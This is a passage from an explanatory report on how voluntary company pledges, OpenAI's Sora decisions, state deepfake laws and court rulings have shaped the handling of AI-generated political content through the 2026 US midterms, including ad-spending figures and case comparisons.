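There are also rival explanations. Kapoor and Narayanan think that false stories mostly reach people who already want to believe them, and that AI does little to change this. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of how people use AI to make political content, found that influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate instead of attacking one, to limit their legal and reputational risks. If that is right, the main restraint was fear of lawsuits and embarrassment,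 and watermarks had little effect.

WIRED's database, however, cannot include deepfakes that safeguards stopped people from making. OpenAI said it had trained its systems to reject requests for images of real people, and ElevenLabs told Warner that it blocked users from cloning the voices of active candidates. The accord, or the policies that companies reported under it, may well have prevented some deepfakes, but the published evidence does not show how many, or whether any of them would have mattered.

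### Sora and Sora 2

The companies' most visible act of restraint in 2024 was limiting access to text-to-video tools, which the accord did not require. Lisa Gilbert had asked them to hold these tools back until there were adequate safeguards, and OpenAI withheld Sora for most of the year. In May, only red-teamers were supposed to be exploring how people might abuse it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he did not expect a release "before an election this year". Google likewise planned to offer Veo, its video generator, only to selected creators at first.

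OpenAI released Sora to the public in December 2024, a month after the election. CyberScoop's *Advocacy group calls on OpenAI to address Sora 2’s deepfake risks* (2025) attributes the delay to concern that people would use the tool for realistic disinformation in an election year. There is no public sign that Gilbert's request influenced the decision. She had also asked OpenAI to wait for laws against political deepfakes, which it did not do.

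OpenAI launched the next version, Sora 2, without such a delay on 30 September 2025, together with a social media app for sharing the videos it made. Sora 2 generates speech and sound along with the video. Six weeks later J.B. Branch, who works on technology companies at Public Citizen, wrote to Altman to demand that he withdraw it. His letter, Public Citizen's *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2* (2025), is considerably angrier in tone than Gilbert's 2024 statement. Branch accused OpenAI of "reckless disregard" for product safety, people's rights over their own likeness and the stability of democracy.

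Much of the letter was about harassment and celebrity fakes, but Branch also warned of deepfake propaganda before the 2026 midterms. He cited a test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, in which Sora 2 produced convincing news-style videos for 16 of 20 known false claims. According to other reports he cited, researchers had got around the safeguards against impersonation within 24 hours of the launch, and free online tools could remove the watermark in under four minutes. He wanted OpenAI to suspend public access indefinitely and work out firm limits with legal experts, civil rights organisations and democracy advocates.

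In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company put visible watermarks and provenance metadata on Sora videos and had search tools for identifying them online. The spokesperson also said it had "multiple guardrails" to stop anyone from generating videos of living people without their consent. OpenAI had tightened its rules on celebrities a month earlier, after complaints from the actor Bryan Cranston and the actors' union.

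This answered only part of Branch's complaint. A consent rule doesn't cover a fake news report that shows no real people, and a watermark helps only until someone crops it out. That autumn, during a standoff over government funding, AI-made videos showed invented people raging about losing their food benefits. Fox News at first reported on the clips as real. Some briefly showed what looked like a Sora watermark, though it is not clear which model made them.

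The Sora 2 letter does not mention the accord, which had lapsed almost a year earlier. Public Citizen appears never to have published its own review of whether the signatories kept their promises, so the Brennan Center's assessment is still the most thorough.

OpenAI eventually withdrew Sora, but not for Public Citizen's reasons. On 24 March 2026 it announced that it would close the app, the website and the API, which let other companies build on the model. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a great deal of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) also mentioned focus and growing demand for computing power, and said that the Sora team would continue research useful for robotics.

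OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April and set 24 September as the closing date for the API. Google and xAI carried on with their own video models, so the technology stayed on the market. Later in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI planned to bring it back.

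## Have binding state laws worked better?

State laws have worked better in that they put legal duties on the campaigns that make political deepfakes, which neither the accord nor the FEC's guidance did. But most of the AI-made advertisements that researchers found in the 2026 midterms had no AI label, enforcement was slow, and courts have struck down laws in California and Hawaii.

### From five states to 31

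Five states had laws on election deepfakes before 2024: California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas and Washington. Public Citizen named them when it launched an online tracker of state bills, and said it and its allies were "working hard to pass the legislation" elsewhere. Montana became the 25th state with such a law in May 2025, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Maryland became the 30th a year later, according to its *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, and Louisiana followed in June 2026.

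It is hard to say how much Public Citizen contributed to this. The group says the bills won support from both parties in every state that passed one. Legislators also had their own interest in the subject because they run for office. But Louisiana's governor vetoed two such bills in 2024, and Virginia's vetoed two in 2025.

Counts of these laws differ, mostly because people disagree on whether to include laws that have expired or been struck down. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, last updated on 15 June 2026, shows enacted laws in 33 states. The group gives a total of 31, apparently because it leaves out Hawaii, where a court struck the law down, and Massachusetts, where the law expired in February 2025. It used to count both, since the entries up to May 2025 add up to 25 only if they are included. Seven more states therefore passed laws in the following year, while the headline total rose by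 five. California still counts because the tracker lists three Californian laws besides the two that a judge has blocked. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 29 states with laws "in effect", according to Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026).

### What the laws require

Most of the state laws are disclosure laws, which allow a political deepfake if it is labeled as AI-made. Some states set the label's exact wording and font size, while others give only general guidelines, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Colorado also requires metadata recording which tool made the deepfake, and when. The accord's signatories had promised only to work toward such provenance signals.

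A few states ban deceptive deepfakes even if they are labeled. Minnesota and Texas ban them for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026). MultiState also puts Oregon in this group, but Axios describes Oregon's law as a disclosure requirement, and state officials are enforcing it as one.

Most states with a time limit regulate only the 90 days before an election, and Texas only the last 30. This keeps the restriction on speech short, but a fake released in the summer can reach a lot of voters before the law applies.

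Enforcement also varies by state. In most states, the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue to have it taken down, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. California lets anyone sue, while in Maryland only the state can act. Penalties range from small fines to prison. Some states require proof that the distributor meant to deceive, while others require only proof that they should have known the content was fake.

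The laws have large gaps. Many apply only to political campaigns and not to ordinary social media users, as The Express Tribune reported in *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. They also typically exempt platforms. A Vermont bill that would have put requirements on platforms failed in May 2026. California passed such a law, but a court struck it down.

### The rulings in California and Hawaii

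On 17 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. AB 2839 banned knowingly and maliciously distributing materially deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, the 60 days after. AB 2655 required large platforms to block such content around elections, label other fakes, and give Californians a way to report what the platforms had missed.

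Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris parody that Elon Musk shared, sued the same day. X, the video site Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee also sued, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*.

Two weeks later John Mendez, a federal judge, blocked most of AB 2839. He accepted that deepfakes posed significant risks, but thought the law also covered humour and satire, and wrote that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he made the block permanent, ruling that the First Amendment leaves it to voters, not the government, to separate true political speech from false.

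Mendez ruled against AB 2655 for a different reason, holding that it conflicted with Section 230 of the federal communications statute. Section 230 generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws. He did not rule on free speech. His order stops California from enforcing AB 2655 only against X and Rumble, but his reasoning applies to any similar service. California appealed in September 2025. Unless a higher court disagrees with Mendez about Section 230, states will struggle to require platforms to do what the signatories promised in Munich, and only Congress could clearly do so.

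A court struck down Hawaii's law on First Amendment grounds. The Wiley Rein alert attributes the rulings against the California and Hawaii laws to missing exemptions for satire, though that does not explain the ruling against California's AB 2655. Montana's law appears to be intact. Public Citizen's tracker lists no ruling against it, and in July 2026 MultiState named only California and Hawaii as states where courts had blocked enforcement.

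Supporters of these laws reply that voters cannot always sort true from false in time. Ilana Beller, who leads Public Citizen's state work on AI, has warned of a deepfake released days or hours before an election, "with no time to debunk it". This is a good reason to worry about deepfakes but a weaker argument for laws that rely on lawsuits, because a candidate faked the night before the vote is unlikely to get a court order in time either. In that case, the law helps only if the threat of a penalty deters people from releasing the fake.

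Narrower laws, such as those that only require a short label, might do better in court. Mendez objected to AB 2839's breadth, and a label restricts a speaker much less than a ban does. But requiring people to add words to their own political speech also raises First Amendment questions, so courts could still strike down disclosure laws.

### Preemption

Congress could preempt, or override, all the state laws at once. In May 2025, a House committee took up a budget proposal that would have barred states for ten years from regulating AI. Public Citizen objected that Congress had passed no protections against campaign deepfakes and was now threatening the states' protections. In July, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the ban.

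The Trump administration then tried other routes, according to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026). It issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and a framework asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. These measures may not affect a law on labelling campaign advertisements. But when Maryland's governor signed that state's law in May 2026, Beller called it "vital" that Congress protect the states' authority.

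Democrats won the Senate and were projected to take the House in the elections of 3 November 2026, which made preemption by Congress unlikely for now. Rijo expects the result to rule it out for at least two years. The result doesn't secure the federal law Public Citizen wants, because President Trump can still veto bills and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. It also left the executive order in place, so the Justice Department can still sue.

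### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The midterms were the first major test for most of these laws, as Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test* noted. The best figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. It had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 campaigns. In 2026 it found far more:

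| Count as of | AI-made ads | Spending | Share with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | More than $137 million | 27% |

The May figures are from *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026), and the September figures are from *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). In the October count, Republican advertisers accounted for 81 percent of the ads and Democrats for 12 percent, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put total spending on AI-generated ads at $187 million. This is still a small part of campaign advertising, which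 had passed $10 billion by late October, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026).

The share of ads with labels may have fallen because the researchers changed how they found ads, rather than because campaigns became less honest. In May they relied mainly on news reports and on ads labelled as AI-made, which would have pushed the share up. By September their staff were also identifying unlabelled ads themselves. They surely still miss ads in which the AI is hard to spot, so the true share with a label is probably below 27 percent.

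Not every unlabelled ad broke a law. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, notes that some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, and many state laws cover only deceptive content. Other ads may have run outside a state's time window, or in a state with no law. The 220 ads ran in 34 states, but the published totals do not separate states with laws from states without them. Comparing the two groups would be the best test of whether the laws change what campaigns do. The figures show only that labelling did not become normal, even with laws in more than half the states.

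Individual cases suggest that enforcement is weak. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, ran an ad in which AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City Mayor Zohran Mamdani stroll through a park and make themselves look bad. The ad stated in small text that Blakeman's campaign had paid for it but did not disclose the use of AI, although state law requires this disclosure, according to *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026).

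The state Democratic Party complained to the Board of Elections about Blakeman's AI ads in August (Hughes, 2026, *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*). In mid-October, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) described what seems to be the same ad, still without a disclaimer.

In Oregon, officials investigated Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican candidate for Congress, over a flurry of AI videos he had posted on social media. OPB (2026) called him a test case for the state's two-year-old disclosure law. He had already lost his primary, so any penalty would come too late for the voters who saw the videos.

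### No second accord

The companies do not appear to have signed a successor accord for the 2026 elections. AI executives signed a new voluntary accord at the White House that September, but it seems to have been about the risks of advanced AI, not election content.

In October, two weeks before the vote, senior Democrats who oversee intelligence and elections wrote to social media companies and AI developers, warning of "backsliding" on election security. They asked for stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*. The accord had addressed much of this, but its commitments had lapsed almost two years earlier, so the lawmakers could only request these safeguards.

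### Two deepfakes under three sets of rules

The accord, the rule Public Citizen wanted from the FEC and a typical disclosure law bind different people, as two real deepfakes show.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire in January 2024. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but Phillips's campaign denied any part in the call.

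The second is an advertisement from the 2026 Senate race in Texas. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis ("God was nonbinary") and drawing in a Bible with crayons. Dale Leal reports that the script put Talarico's real remarks in an invented scene. Twenty seconds in, the advertisement displayed a notice at the bottom of the screen that AI had generated "certain video content".

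None of the three sets of rules was in force for the robocall, and the accord had lapsed by the time of Paxton's ad. The table shows what would have happened if they had applied.

| | Whom it binds | The Biden robocall | Paxton's ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accord | Companies that signed | Covers ElevenLabs, whose tools made the voice, but not Kramer | Platforms must consider a response, but may leave the ad up |
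| The FEC rule | Federal candidates and their agents | Covers Kramer only if he was acting for a campaign | Covers Paxton, whose label may fall short |
| A typical disclosure law | Whoever pays for or distributes the deepfake; in some states only campaigns | Covers Kramer in most versions, but not ElevenLabs | Covers Paxton's campaign, whose label may be enough |

The robocall is the stronger case for binding rules. It was meant to suppress votes for Biden, which is the kind of damage the FEC's statute covers, and it didn't reveal who was really behind it. So even on Sean Cooksey's narrow reading, a candidate's agent who made such a call would probably have broken the law. If Kramer acted alone, though, only a state law would have applied to him.

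New Hampshire passed two deepfake laws in the summer of 2024, too late to use against Steve Kramer, who had commissioned the fake Biden robocall that January. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under older rules against faking caller ID, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. A disclosure law would have made him easier to punish, but a man trying to trick people out of voting would not have labeled the call. ElevenLabs, whose software was used to clone Biden's voice, had the best chance of stopping the call in advance, but state laws of this type don't cover such companies.

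Paxton's ad raises a different problem because it did have a label. The label came late and did not say that the events were unreal. Public Citizen's proposed rule would have required that statement, but the label might have satisfied many state laws, which are less demanding.

Texas has no disclosure law for AI ads. A 2025 bill that would have created one passed only the state House (Texas Tribune, 2026). Paxton's label may therefore be a response to Facebook, Instagram and YouTube's own disclosure rules for political ads rather than to state law.

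The state's 30-day ban applies even to labelled deepfakes, but Paxton could argue that a scene this absurd deceived nobody. Talarico, however, said the ads were "lying about a candidate in this race" and that he had tried to ban AI deepfakes through legislation. Travis Ridout, a director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false claims in such ads can influence voters even when they recognise that the ads use AI. If Ridout is right, even a prominent label would remove only part of the harm.
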